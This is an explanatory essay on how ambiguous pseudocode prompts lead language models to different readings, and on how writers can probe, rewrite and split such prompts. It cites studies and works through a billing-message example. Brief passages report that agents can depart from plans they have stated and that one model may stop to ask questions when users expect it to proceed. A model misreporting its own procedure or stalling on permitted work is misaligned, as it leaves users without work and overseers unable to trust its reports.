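In one description, the task was to write a program that removes repeating connections from a network. If the input lists A–B, A–B and B–C, removing every connection that occurs more than once leaves only B–C, while removing just the extra copies leaves A–B and B–C. An example in the description supported the first interpretation, but all 20 programs by DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. The entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have classified the description as unambiguous.

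Another description gave a pyramid's height without specifying whether it was the vertical height or the slant height, measured up the middle of a triangular face. Again, every program behaved the same way and failed the example. A single probe would separate the two meanings. For a square base with sides of 6 and a height of 4, the total surface area is 36 + 4 × (6 × 4 ÷ 2) = 84 if 4 is the slant height. If 4 is the vertical height, the slant height is 5 and the surface area is 96.

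A majority vote can also choose the wrong program. In one task that involved swapping the case of all letters and replacing the vowels, only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs swapped the case of every letter, as the example required, while the other 90% swapped only the consonants. The entropy of this split is 0.47 bits, which looks like mild disagreement even though most of the programs are wrong.

The method therefore requires an intended answer for each probe. Jia and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence by having GPT-4o rewrite descriptions from *HumanEval+*, a set of 164 programming problems. Rewriting them only to reduce entropy raised the rate of correct programs by 0.9%, rewriting them only to match the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%.

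Asking models whether a description was ambiguous worked badly in one baseline, where each model judged the descriptions itself and rewrote those it considered ambiguous. GPT-4o rewrote 63% of the descriptions in one benchmark and 83% in another, while Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote 15% and 37%. The rate of correct programs fell for all three models on both benchmarks. Newer models may do this better, but these results are a good reason to test what a model does as well as ask what it finds unclear.

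A shared default may also be what the writer wanted. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share of cases was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning needed only in bad weather. Testing rare conditions is therefore especially worthwhile.

In the same experiments, 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20% after a model update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o released less than three months apart, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. A writer who depends on a default should keep the probes and rerun them after every update.

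### Finding inputs on which readings differ

Different readings of a prompt can also produce the same output on every input the writer tries. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *STUDENTEVAL* when they counted how many different functions a model wrote from one prompt. They collected 1,749 prompts for 48 problems from 80 students who had taken one programming course. For each prompt, they ran the generated functions on the inputs from the problem's three or four tests and recorded the outputs. Different outputs show that two functions differ, but functions with the same outputs may still differ on other inputs, so the count is a lower limit.

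StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, produced an average of between 1.9 and 2.4 functions per prompt, depending on whether the prompt had succeeded and whether it was the student's first or last attempt. One prompt that had worked the first time produced at least seven functions. The instruction was to capitalize every other letter of each word, starting with the first letter in odd-length words and the second in even-length words.

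That prompt doesn't specify what happens to letters that are already capitals. For "HeLLo", a function that leaves the other letters alone returns "HeLLO", and one that makes them lower case returns "HeLlO". A test with only lower-case words can't distinguish these functions. Some of the seven functions may be mistakes rather than different readings of the prompt. A function that always began with the first letter, for example, would contradict the prompt, and StarCoderBase was weak enough by today's standards to make such mistakes.

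A program can search for revealing inputs instead of relying on existing tests. *Guardrails* (Pawagi and Kumar, 2023) describes a tool that does this for short Python functions. The tool collects up to ten versions of a function from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and makes small changes to them to add variety. It runs them on automatically generated inputs and records any crashes. Then it discards the versions that contradict the programmer's examples and looks for an input on which two of the remaining versions differ. Finally, it shows the programmer the simplest inputs it found and leaves the expected outputs blank.

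Their main example is a function that should return the first non-zero value in a list. The tool found the empty list, for which Copilot's versions either returned 0 or stopped with one of two kinds of error. It also found a list containing only `nan` ("not a number"), which is a useful input because the writer may not want `nan` to count as a non-zero value. However, the two versions that Pawagi and Kumar describe in detail both return `nan` for that list, and the tool counts them as different only because Python doesn't treat `nan` as equal to itself. Grouping a prompt's outputs too strictly can create false groups in the same way.

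Pawagi and Kumar tested the tool on 15 functions with one to three known ambiguities each. Given only a function's name and the types of its inputs and output, the tool found 69% of the ambiguities. With a description and several examples, it found 93%, even though the examples didn't cover the ambiguous cases. Copilot's chat feature, when asked to generate tests, found 49% and 68% respectively. Both tools' figures are the best of five runs, so a single run would probably find fewer. The tool can't handle functions that call helper functions, which excludes most pseudocode prompts.

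### When there is no program to test

When a model turns pseudocode into a program, it fills the gaps once. An engineer can then run the program on a thousand inputs to learn how that interpretation behaves. When a model carries out the pseudocode itself, each run gives one output for one input, and the model may fill the gaps differently on the next run.

Results from separate probes therefore can't safely be combined. Suppose the model favours the earlier complaint in half the runs on the tie probe, and identifies repeats by customer in half the runs on the repeat probe. It might be using two readings, each half of the time, or four readings, each a quarter of the time. The probe with four complaints distinguishes these cases because the model has to fill both gaps in each run.

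Babe and colleagues' lower limit doesn't apply here either, because two runs that follow the same reading of the prompt can give different outputs if the model makes a mistake in one of them. An answer that appears in six of 20 runs is more likely to reflect a reading of the prompt rather than a mistake than one that appears once, although a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

A writer could still have a model turn the pseudocode into a dozen Python programs, search for inputs on which their outputs differ, and run the original prompt on those inputs. Any undefined helper would need a fixed table of answers, so the search would find gaps in ordering, tie-breaking and state but not in how the helper judges borderline items. The model might also fill a gap differently when it writes code than when it carries out the pseudocode, so only runs of the prompt itself count as evidence.

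Another shortcut is to have the model state how it interprets the prompt before it starts. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents in its experiments could deviate from the plans they had stated. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 0.48 to 0.92 when each type of plan had its own system for carrying it out, instead of one general method. The stated interpretation is a useful guess about what the model did, but the writer should check it against the output.

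### Wrong answers from exact instructions

A prompt with no gaps can still produce wrong answers. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with code in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They used 40 tasks with a single correct answer, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, and the researchers compared three ways of getting an answer:

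| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.21% |
| The model writes Python code and simulates it | 17.37% |
| Python runs the same code | 48.84% |

Writing the solution as code made almost no difference when the model had to execute the code itself. The 0.15-point gap between the first two rows is well within chance. Running the code in Python added 31.47 points.

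In 33.08% of attempts, running the code in Python gave the right answer but the model's simulation gave a wrong one. The reverse happened in 1.61%. When the program gave the right answer in Python, the model therefore simulated it incorrectly about two-thirds of the time (33.08 ÷ 48.84 = 68%). A working Python program defines every function it calls and gives a definite result for every tie, so missing instructions can't explain these errors. But the model wrote the program and its answer in one go, so it may sometimes have skipped the simulation and guessed.

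On one group of five tasks, which included sorting and scheduling, all of the methods failed on all 68 problems. Models have been able to write sorting programs for years, so the likely cause is a mismatch between the programs' outputs and the format or conventions of the expected answers. The low scores therefore don't mean that models fail to follow code 83% of the time. The same mismatch would affect all three methods, so the differences between them are more informative than the scores.

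### Results from stronger models

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Tong and colleagues repeated the comparison with two stronger models on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 got 41.43% right by simulating its code, while running programs written by the same method in Python got 54.01% right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 73.42% right by simulation and 77.54% with Python. Python stayed ahead, but by much less. The Opus figures cover only 158 simulated answers and 138 Python results, so the two sets may not come from the same problems.

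*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) found far fewer errors. It tested whether four reasoning models could predict what 427 working pieces of code would return for 12 inputs each. The inputs included ordinary cases, extreme ones such as empty lists, and invalid ones that should cause an error. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%. Tong and colleagues also tested one of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got only 20.5% of their problems right by simulation. The tasks and the set-up must therefore account for much of the difference.

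Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the remaining errors into nine categories, including skipping a statement, misreading the input and reporting a different result from the one the model had worked out. A writer who sees only the answer could mistake some of these errors for the effect of a gap in the prompt.

Longer procedures make execution errors more likely, even when every step is specified exactly. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, found that average accuracy across 15 models fell from 63% on arithmetic procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. Stronger models can handle much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table that paired words with numbers and asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. The longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80%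 of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make even fewer errors. So when a strong model gives different answers on a probe of two to four short reviews, the cause is more likely to be a gap in the prompt than faulty execution. With a weaker model or a list of several hundred reviews, either could easily be the cause.

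The control probe helps to tell execution errors from inconsistent tie-breaking. It should be about as long as the other probes. Every reading of the prompt gives the same answer on it, so any other answer is an execution error. Suppose the model gets the control probe wrong in 5% of runs and returns the later complaint in 6 of 20 runs on the tie probe. If it always favoured the earlier complaint and returned the later one only by mistake, also in 5% of runs, six or more such answers would occur in about one in 3,000 tests of 20 runs.

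Another check is to add the missing rule to the prompt and rerun the same probe. If adding "on equal stars, return the earlier complaint" stops the later complaint from appearing in the answers, the missing rule caused the split. If the later complaint still appears in six of 20 runs, the model isn't following the rule, and rewording the tie-break is unlikely to be enough.

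## Rewriting a pseudocode prompt so that one procedure remains

Once tests have shown which gaps affect the output, the writer can close them by editing the prompt. The example below is small enough to follow by hand from the first draft to the finished prompt.

### Four messages and eight readings

A software company receives four messages. Somebody has already given each one an urgency number, and a higher number means more urgent.

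| Message | Text | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | "I was charged twice" | 3 |
| M2 | "Charged twice, and the app crashes" | 3 |
| M3 | "The price page shows a wrong amount and I am about to buy" | 4 |
| M4 | "Refund missing after ten days" | 3 |

The prompt should find the two most urgent messages about billing:

```
for each message in order:
    if is_relevant(message, "billing") and not is_duplicate(message, kept):
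        add it to kept
return the top 2 in kept by urgency
```

Three gaps affect the result. M3 concerns a price, but the customer hasn't paid anything yet, so it may or may not be relevant to billing. M2 repeats M1's complaint and adds a new one, so it may or may not be a duplicate. Three of the messages also have the same urgency, and the prompt doesn't specify whether ties go to the earliest or the latest. With two options for each gap, there are eight readings:

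| Is M3 relevant? | Does M2 duplicate M1? | Ties go to | Messages kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Earliest | M1, M3, M4 | [M3, M1] |
| Yes | Yes | Latest | M1, M3, M4 | [M3, M4] |
| Yes | No | Earliest | M1, M2, M3, M4 | [M3, M1] |
| Yes | No | Latest | M1, M2, M3, M4 | [M3, M4] |
| No | Yes | Earliest | M1, M4 | [M1, M4] |
| No | Yes | Latest | M1, M4 | [M4, M1] |
| No | No | Earliest | M1, M2, M4 | [M1, M2] |
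| No | No | Latest | M1, M2, M4 | [M4, M2] |

The eight readings return six different lists. Two of the lists, [M1, M4] and [M4, M1], contain the same messages, so there are five different sets. Every message appears in at least one set.

The first four rows show how one gap can hide another. If M3 is relevant, it comes first and leaves one place for the tied messages. That place goes to M1 if ties go to the earliest message, or to M4 if they go to the latest. M2 is between them and never gets it, so the result is the same whether or not M2 is a duplicate. If a model always counted M3 as relevant, these four messages would not show how it handles duplicates.

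### Adding one rule at a time

Suppose the list goes to a team that corrects payments, and the writer adds three rules for it:

| Rule | Results it removes | Results that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant message is about a charge, refund or invoice already issued | [M3, M1], [M3, M4] | [M1, M4], [M4, M1], [M1, M2], [M4, M2] |
| A message that repeats the same charge complaint is a duplicate, even if it adds another complaint | [M1, M2], [M4, M2] | [M1, M4], [M4, M1] |
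| Ties go to the earliest message | [M4, M1] | [M1, M4] |

The writer can add the rules in any order and get the same final result, but the order changes how much each rule appears to do. The tie-breaking rule removes only one list when added last, but would have reduced six lists to three if added first. It is also the shortest of the three rules and needs no judgement, so it's a good place to start.

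A writer can close a gap with the wrong rule. The definition of relevance excludes M3, the most urgent message, which makes sense for a team that corrects payments but not for one that looks after the website. The loop can also do something unwanted even when every step is specified. If M2 had an urgency of 5, the loop would still drop it as a duplicate because it would already have kept M1. To keep the more urgent of two duplicates, the writer would have to change the procedure.

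### The finished prompt

Here is a version that includes the three rules and closes some smaller gaps:

```
Carry out this procedure on the messages at the end.
Each message has an id, a text and an urgency number.
A higher number means more urgent.

is_relevant(m)
  Use only the text of m. Return yes, no or unclear.
  Return yes if m is about a charge, refund or invoice already issued.
  A refund that the customer is still waiting for counts as issued.
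  Reason: the team can only correct payments that customers have made.
  Examples:
    "My invoice has the wrong address" -> yes
    "What does the yearly plan cost?" -> no
    "There's a problem with my payment" -> unclear

is_duplicate(m, k)
  Use only the texts of m and k. Return yes, no or unclear.
  Return yes if m repeats k's complaint about a charge, refund or
  invoice, even if m adds another complaint.
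  A wrong charge and a missing refund are different complaints.
  Examples:
    k "Wrong address on my invoice"
    m "My invoice has the wrong address and I can't log in" -> yes
    k "My invoice is late"
    m "My invoice has the wrong address" -> no
    k "You billed me for the wrong plan"
    m "My bill is wrong" -> unclear

kept = []
unresolved = []
for each m in messages, from first to last:
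    relevant = is_relevant(m)
    duplicate = no
    if relevant is yes:
        call is_duplicate(m, k) once for each k in kept
        if any answer is yes, duplicate = yes
        else if any answer is unclear, duplicate = unclear
    if relevant is unclear or duplicate is unclear:
        add m to unresolved
    else if relevant is yes and duplicate is no:
        add m to kept
    write one line: id, relevant, duplicate, kept, unresolved

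sort kept by urgency, highest first,
  then by place in messages, earliest first
return the first 2 ids in kept, or all of them if there are fewer
also return the ids in unresolved
add one sentence that introduces the list (any wording is acceptable)
stop after one pass through messages
```

The state lines for the four messages should contain these values:

| Message | Relevant | Duplicate | Kept | Unresolved |
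|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | yes | no | [M1] | [] |
| M2 | yes | yes | [M1] | [] |
| M3 | no | no | [M1] | [] |
| M4 | yes | no | [M1, M4] | [] |

M1 and M4 have the same urgency and M1 comes first, so the result is [M1, M4]. None of the four messages appears in the prompt's examples, so the writer can still use the messages as probe inputs. If the prompt had included M3 with the answer "no", a correct result for M3 would show only that the model could copy the answer.

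### What the added lines do

Each helper now has a *contract*, a short description of what it may use, how it decides and what it may return. The line "use only the text of m" prevents the model from treating M3 as relevant because of its high urgency number. The line also affects `is_duplicate`. The texts don't identify the senders, so if two customers were each charged twice, the second complaint counts as a duplicate. This works for a list of different problems, but it would leave the second customer out of a list of people who need a reply.

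*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, recommends examples that cover edge cases and vary enough to prevent unintended patterns. If every example marked "yes" contained the word "invoice", the model might base its answer on the word instead of the rule. For classification tasks, Anthropic suggests a separate field that accepts only valid labels, which prevents answers such as "probably" but not incorrect labels.

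The same guide recommends giving reasons for instructions. Its example is an instruction never to use ellipses because a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The reason in the billing prompt could help with a case that the examples don't cover, such as a free trial that becomes a paid subscription tomorrow. The customer hasn't paid yet, so the team has nothing to correct.

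The sort key ends in a field with a different value for every message. Messages can tie on urgency, but no two have the same place in the list, so sorting by urgency and then by place gives a total order. Customer name or time of arrival wouldn't work as the last field, because two messages can share either. If the messages might come in a different order next time, a permanent message number is better than the place in the list.

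The variables `relevant` and `duplicate` store each verdict, so the model doesn't have to judge the same message again at the next condition. The two lists start empty, and the state line shows both along with the latest verdicts. The prompt also specifies what to return when fewer than two messages qualify. Otherwise a model might add an irrelevant message to reach two.

The phrase "any wording is acceptable" shows that the prompt leaves the wording open on purpose. Without it, the next person to edit the prompt might mistake the missing rule for an oversight.

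### A place for doubtful cases

The first draft had no branch for an ambiguous message such as "There's a problem with my payment", where the payment may or may not have gone through. Google's advice on Gemini 3 includes a prompt with such a branch. The model must first check whether it can access a newspaper's home page, and if it can't verify this, it must write "No Info" and stop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also warns that missing evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no".

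The billing prompt puts doubtful messages in `unresolved` and continues, so the result is provisional until a person has checked them. A doubtful message with an urgency of 2 couldn't displace M1 or M4 by itself, but if it came before M4 and made the same complaint, keeping it would turn M4 into a duplicate.

In a conversation, the model could ask the user instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, as filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. It is more likely to ask than earlier models, and OpenAI warns that it may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions. A question helps a writer who is still drafting the prompt, but when the prompt runs overnight, nobody can answer until morning, so a list of unresolved messages is more useful.

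### Definitions contain undefined words

The rule for relevance depends on the words "about" and "issued", which are undefined. In M4, the customer has waited ten days for a refund that the company may never have sent. If "issued" means "sent", M4 might not be relevant, and the result could be just [M1]. The finished prompt therefore counts a refund that the customer is still waiting for, but it leaves open whether a customer who has asked for a refund and received no reply is "waiting" for one.

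A writer could go on like this indefinitely. If every definition introduced two new undefined terms, ten rounds would require 1,023 definitions (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) and leave 1,024 terms undefined.

Some definitions do reach an end. Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, describe a task involving Jacobsthal numbers, which the original prompt didn't define. The repaired version added that J(0) = 0, J(1) = 1 and, for larger n,

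J(n) = J(n − 1) + 2 × J(n − 2)

This gives 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 11 and so on. Only addition and multiplication remain, and everyone carries those out the same way.

A definition of an everyday term is precise enough when people would apply its words the same way to the inputs the prompt will receive, even though it doesn't reduce to arithmetic. Anthropic recommends asking a colleague who knows little about the task to follow the prompt. If the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. A stricter test is to have two colleagues follow the prompt separately on the same messages, because one person can follow an unintended reading without feeling confused.

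A writer can also leave a word undefined if its meaning doesn't affect the output. M2 is partly about a charge and partly about an app crash, so readers could disagree on whether it's "about" a charge. But the loop drops M2 either way, as irrelevant or as a duplicate. The definition of "about" would matter only if M2 came before M1.

Rare cases may not justify another rule. If a prompt handles 10,000 messages a month and three of them concern unanswered refund requests, a person can deal with those three in a few minutes, provided the model marks them as unresolved. An extra rule would make the prompt longer for all 10,000 messages. It would still be worth adding if an error could cost a customer thousands of pounds.

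However precisely the writer defines the helpers, their results will still vary somewhat on borderline messages, and some models no longer offer a setting to reduce this. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 models that reason before they answer, and users can't switch off reasoning in Astra. Writers who used temperature 0 to make an ambiguous prompt more repeatable will need another method with these models.

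### Does more detail help?

Advice to be specific is common. Google warns that vague prompts leave a model too many paths and force it to make assumptions, and Schmid (2025), in *Gemini 3 Prompting*, recommends defining ambiguous terms. Neither gives measurements. Three recent studies examine the effect of detail, but only in code generation, not in models that carry out pseudocode themselves.

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, wrote up to 41 versions of each prompt, with descriptions ranging from nothing at all to a full account of the solution. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved these shares of HumanEval's 164 exercises and of a harder set of 60 problems about parallel programming:

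| Description | HumanEval | Parallel programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Fullest version | 0.860 | 0.967 |
| Original benchmark prompt | 0.866 | 0.667 |

More detail mostly helped, and on the harder problems it continued to help at greater lengths. On HumanEval, a summary of up to 100 words did as well as the fullest version, which solved about ten fewer problems than the 200-word summary.

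The score of 0.967 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4.1 was given the correct solution when it wrote the fullest descriptions. Zi and colleagues then revised or regenerated 19 of the 60 parallel programming descriptions so that this same Qwen model would pass at least 80% of the time. The shorter summaries came from those descriptions, so they may also contain hints about the solution. The experiment shows that a model benefits from a good account of the solution, which isn't quite the same as benefiting from precise requirements.

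Zi and colleagues also found that descriptions of inputs and outputs, edge cases and individual steps became much more common in the summaries as the word limit rose. These details could plausibly explain the improvement, but the experiment didn't add or remove each kind separately.

Midolo and colleagues took tasks that a model had failed in all ten attempts, showed the model its test errors until it produced a working program, and had it rewrite the prompt. They compared the old and new versions of 627 prompts. Of the changes, 57% included algorithmic details or definitions, 44% specified inputs and outputs, 24% added examples, and 23% added conditions that the result must meet. A prompt could belong to several of these groups. In one task about converting numbers to binary, the original prompt didn't specify how to write negative numbers, and the new version specified a minus sign in front.

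These figures show which details the models added, but not how much each one helped. A new prompt counted as a success if one of ten programs passed, so some of the "repaired" prompts may still fail most of the time. Still, the changes resemble the additions to the billing prompt. A few made names consistent. In one task, the function's inputs were "data" and "target", but the description called the second one "destination".

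### When removing a rule improves the result

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, instead removed one requirement from each prompt. Ten models then wrote one program per prompt at temperature 0. The share of correct programs fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, but by only 0.9 points on 1,055 longer programming contest problems from *LiveCodeBench*.

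The longer problems often contain the same information in several places. One is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the problem has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily small. But the prompt still has the example that n = 5 and k = 4 give 18, the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and a model can recover the missing requirement from it. The borderline examples in the billing prompt back up its definitions in the same way.

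On some problems, removing a requirement turned a wrong program into a correct one. In one problem, the task was to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. A model used the longest single road in its formula when the prompt included a line limiting road lengths to 10⁹, but correctly used the longest path through the network when that line was removed. Akli and colleagues think the limit and a nearby warning about overflow led the model to the wrong method.

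The pattern is weaker than the title suggests. On the contest problems, removing a requirement fixed an average of 29 programs per model and broke 39. Vaguer wording with the same requirements fixed 41 and broke 43, so many programs switched between right and wrong even when no requirement was removed. On HumanEval, removing a requirement broke about five programs for each one it fixed.

Akli and colleagues put more weight on improvements that occurred in at least two models. After lines were removed, the ten models showed 294 improvements in total, and 27 contest problems improved in at least two models. If each model's improvements had fallen on random problems, about 31 problems would have improved in two or more. Agreement between the models is therefore not good evidence that the removed lines were harmful. After the wording was made vaguer, 69 problems improved in at least two models,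 slightly more than the roughly 58 expected by chance.

The removed lines also differed from the gaps in the billing prompt. In 20 of the 27 problems, the removed line gave a range of values or a limit on size. Only three problems lost a rule about uniqueness, ordering or something else outside the main categories. The study gives no reason to remove a tie-breaking rule, but it suggests leaving out facts the procedure doesn't use. For example, the billing prompt doesn't mention that urgency numbers go up to 5, because no step depends on it.

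### Exact results without unnecessary steps

Extra rules can also make a model more likely to miss one. *FollowBench* tests instruction following by adding constraints to a task one level at a time. *Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following* (Kumar, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) reports results on it for small models. An ordinarily trained version of Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint in 51% of cases at the first level and 8% at the fifth. Some of that fall is inevitable because the model has more to get wrong, but the share of individual constraints it met also fell, from 51% to 39%. Stronger models handle far more rules, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warned in 2025 that GPT-5 models could struggle with vague or conflicting instructions.

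OpenAI's guide advises against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt to GPT-5.5. Older prompts often over-specified the process because earlier models needed more help, and the extra steps can add noise or produce mechanical answers. The guide recommends describing the desired outcome and listing steps only if each one is required. It reserves words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, such as required output fields.

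This is compatible with closing gaps, because a prompt can specify the result exactly without describing how to reach it. The procedure in the billing prompt could become a short paragraph:

```
Consider only messages about a charge, refund or invoice already issued.
If a message repeats a complaint from an earlier one, ignore it.
Return the two most urgent that remain. On equal urgency, put the
earlier one first.
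```

This also returns [M1, M4] on the four messages. If the writer needs only the result, many procedures are acceptable. For example, a model could sort the messages before or after removing duplicates, provided it gets the right answer.

But the short version isn't always equivalent to the loop. Suppose three messages arrive in this order:

| Message | Text |
|---|---|
| X | "I was charged twice" |
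| Y | "Charged twice, and my refund is missing" |
| Z | "My refund is missing" |

The loop keeps X and drops Y as a duplicate. Because Y isn't in `kept`, the loop compares Z only with X and keeps Z. The short version ignores Y too, but it also ignores Z because Z repeats part of Y, an earlier message, so the complaint about the missing refund is lost. The prompt therefore needs the step that compares each message only with those already kept. The writer could add "that you have kept" after "an earlier one" so that the short version also keeps Z.

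OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly, which makes small differences in wording matter more. A model that followed the short version exactly would lose the refund complaint, while one that interpreted it more loosely might detect that something had gone wrong.

### Asking the model to restate the procedure

A writer doesn't have to find every gap alone. One option is to give the model the draft prompt and a few typical inputs, and have it write out the procedure it would follow before it runs anything:

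```
Rewrite this procedure as numbered steps. Define every helper.
Include starting values, tie-breaking rules and when to stop.
Mark each line as GIVEN if the prompt states it and ASSUMED if not.
```

For the first billing prompt, the answer might contain "ASSUMED: a question about prices is relevant to billing." The writer would then see that M3 will be in the list and could correct the rule before it affected any result. OpenAI suggests a similar instruction for finding out why GPT-6 has paused or departed from the user's intent. Its sample has the model quote the line responsible and distinguish explicit requirements from its own interpretation.

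The typical inputs matter because a restatement can be as vague as the original. Without them, the model may define `is_relevant` as "returns yes if the message relates to billing", which leaves unclear which messages relate to billing. Including M3 requires the model to specify whether a wrong price counts.

It's better to restate the procedure once, correct it and put the corrected text in the prompt than to have every run restate it. If each run writes its own version, one may count price questions as relevant while another excludes them. Someone could find the difference in the records, but the results would still be inconsistent. The corrected prompt still needs testing because, as the earlier experiments with agents showed, a model may depart from a plan it has stated.

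Kumar and colleagues trained models to make this kind of restatement automatically. They took training examples, each with an instruction and an answer, and inserted a pseudocode version of the instruction before the answer. A larger model wrote most of these versions. For one large group of tasks, they also checked whether a model could reach the right answer from the pseudocode alone, and had the pseudocode revised if it couldn't. After training, a user could write in plain English, and the model would write the pseudocode before answering.

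Unlike the code-generation studies, this one mainly tested whether models follow instructions correctly. The researchers trained six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without pseudocode. Training with pseudocode improved scores on instruction-following tests by a relative 8% to 21%. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.39 to 0.46 on a test of following rules about wording and format.

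Pseudocode training also lowered some scores. Both Granite models did worse on *FollowBench*, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.81 to 0.52 on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, perhaps because such questions have little structure for pseudocode to clarify.

The method could let a writer see how a model interpreted the prompt, but only if the model's answer follows the pseudocode. Kumar and colleagues didn't directly test whether it does. In one small experiment with 20 problems per task, they started the models' responses with pseudocode written either by people or by a model. All six models scored higher on average with the human-written pseudocode, by 0.03 to 0.12. This suggests that the pseudocode affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the models carried it out line by line.

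A more direct test would be to alter the restated procedure, as Xin altered the written states, and let the model continue. In the billing case, a researcher could change "ties go to the earliest" to "ties go to the latest". If the model still returned [M1, M4] instead of [M4, M1], the restatement wouldn't be a reliable record of what the model did.

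## Giving order and state to code and only the judgements to the model

Even when a writer closes the gaps in a prompt, the model still has to follow it. The alternative is *hybrid execution*, in which an interpreter runs the ordinary code and a model answers only the calls that need judgement.

### Python first, then the model

*Chain of Code*, which supplied the fruit-counting program, is an early example. The model first writes a program for the question, and Python then tries to run it one line at a time. When a line runs successfully, Python updates the state. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the state, and writes the next state. Python then continues from that state with the next line. At the end, the system reads the answer from the variable `answer`.

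Li and colleagues illustrate this with three lines:

| Line | Who carries it out | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `answer = 0` | Python | answer = 0 |
| `answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")` | The model, after Python fails | answer = 1 |
| `answer += 1` | Python | answer = 2 |

Python fails on the second line because nobody has defined `is_sarcastic`. The model treats the remark as sarcastic and writes the new state, so it makes a judgement and also does an addition. Adding 1 to 0 is easy, but in a long count the model might have to copy and increase a number like 4,817. It's safer to split the line:

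```
sarcastic = is_sarcastic("you don't say")
answer += sarcastic
```

The model now supplies only the verdict. Python does the addition, counting "true" as 1. The fruit-counting program already separates the two steps this way.

Python can also fail for reasons unrelated to judgement. A misspelled variable name causes an error, and so does `average = total / count` when the count is zero. Normally the error would alert the programmer, but Chain of Code passes any failed line to the model, which may write a plausible value instead. A similar system can avoid this by listing the helpers that go to the model and letting every other error stop the program.

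### What Python and the model each contribute

Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, Chain of Code scored 84%, while chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language, scored 72%. With GPT-4, Chain of Code scored 91% and chain-of-thought prompting 88%, so the earlier 12-point gain is not a guide to current models.

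The researchers also changed who ran the program. These are the average scores with text-davinci-003:

| Who runs the program | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 80% | 18% | 48% |
| The model only, giving just the answer | 50% | 63% | 57% |
| The model only, writing out the states | 58% | 68% | 63% |
| Python, or the model with written states if the program fails | 95% | 70% | 82% |
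| Python and the model, line by line | 95% | 74% | 84% |

The second and third rows are closest to an ordinary pseudocode prompt. Writing out the states added 6 points, and using Python line by line added another 21. Python alone scored zero on 11 of the 23 tasks because it can't run a program that depends on an undefined helper.

Switching line by line was only 2 points better than the simpler method in the fourth row, and the whole difference comes from Hyperbaton, a task that asks for the sentence with its adjectives in the usual English order. Accuracy on that task rose from 62% to 98%. Over the other 22 tasks, the gains and losses in the rounded scores cancel out. On Logical Deduction, for instance, accuracy fell from 79% to 68%.

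Hyperbaton suits the method because it needs a small judgement followed by exact lookup and counting. The model classifies each adjective. Python then looks up the type's place in a fixed order, in which size is 2, shape 4, colour 5, origin 6 and material 7, and counts the neighbouring pairs whose numbers rise. "Small square grey Japanese cloth shoe" gives 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, with four rising pairs. "Small grey square cloth Japanese shoe" gives 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, with two, so the program chooses the first.

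The program gives the helper a list of valid types, which limits what it should return but doesn't specify how to classify a word. Suppose option A is "grey square box", option B is "square grey box", and the model classifies both adjectives as colours. Each option gives 5, 5 and has no rising pair, so they tie. The program picks the winner with `np.argmax`, whose built-in rule for ties is to return the first maximum, regardless of adjective order. It therefore picks A, which has the wrong order.

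How a writer divides a task into lines also affects the scores. Three people independently wrote example programs for the same four tasks. The average scores were similar, from 73% to 77%, but scores on Logical Deduction ranged from 43% to 64%.

### Prompts that read and write a program's variables

Chain of Code passes the state back and forth as text, and the model can't modify custom Python objects. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) proposes *shared program state*, which gives prompts direct access to a program's variables, objects and control flow. The paper's Nightjar system provides this for Python.

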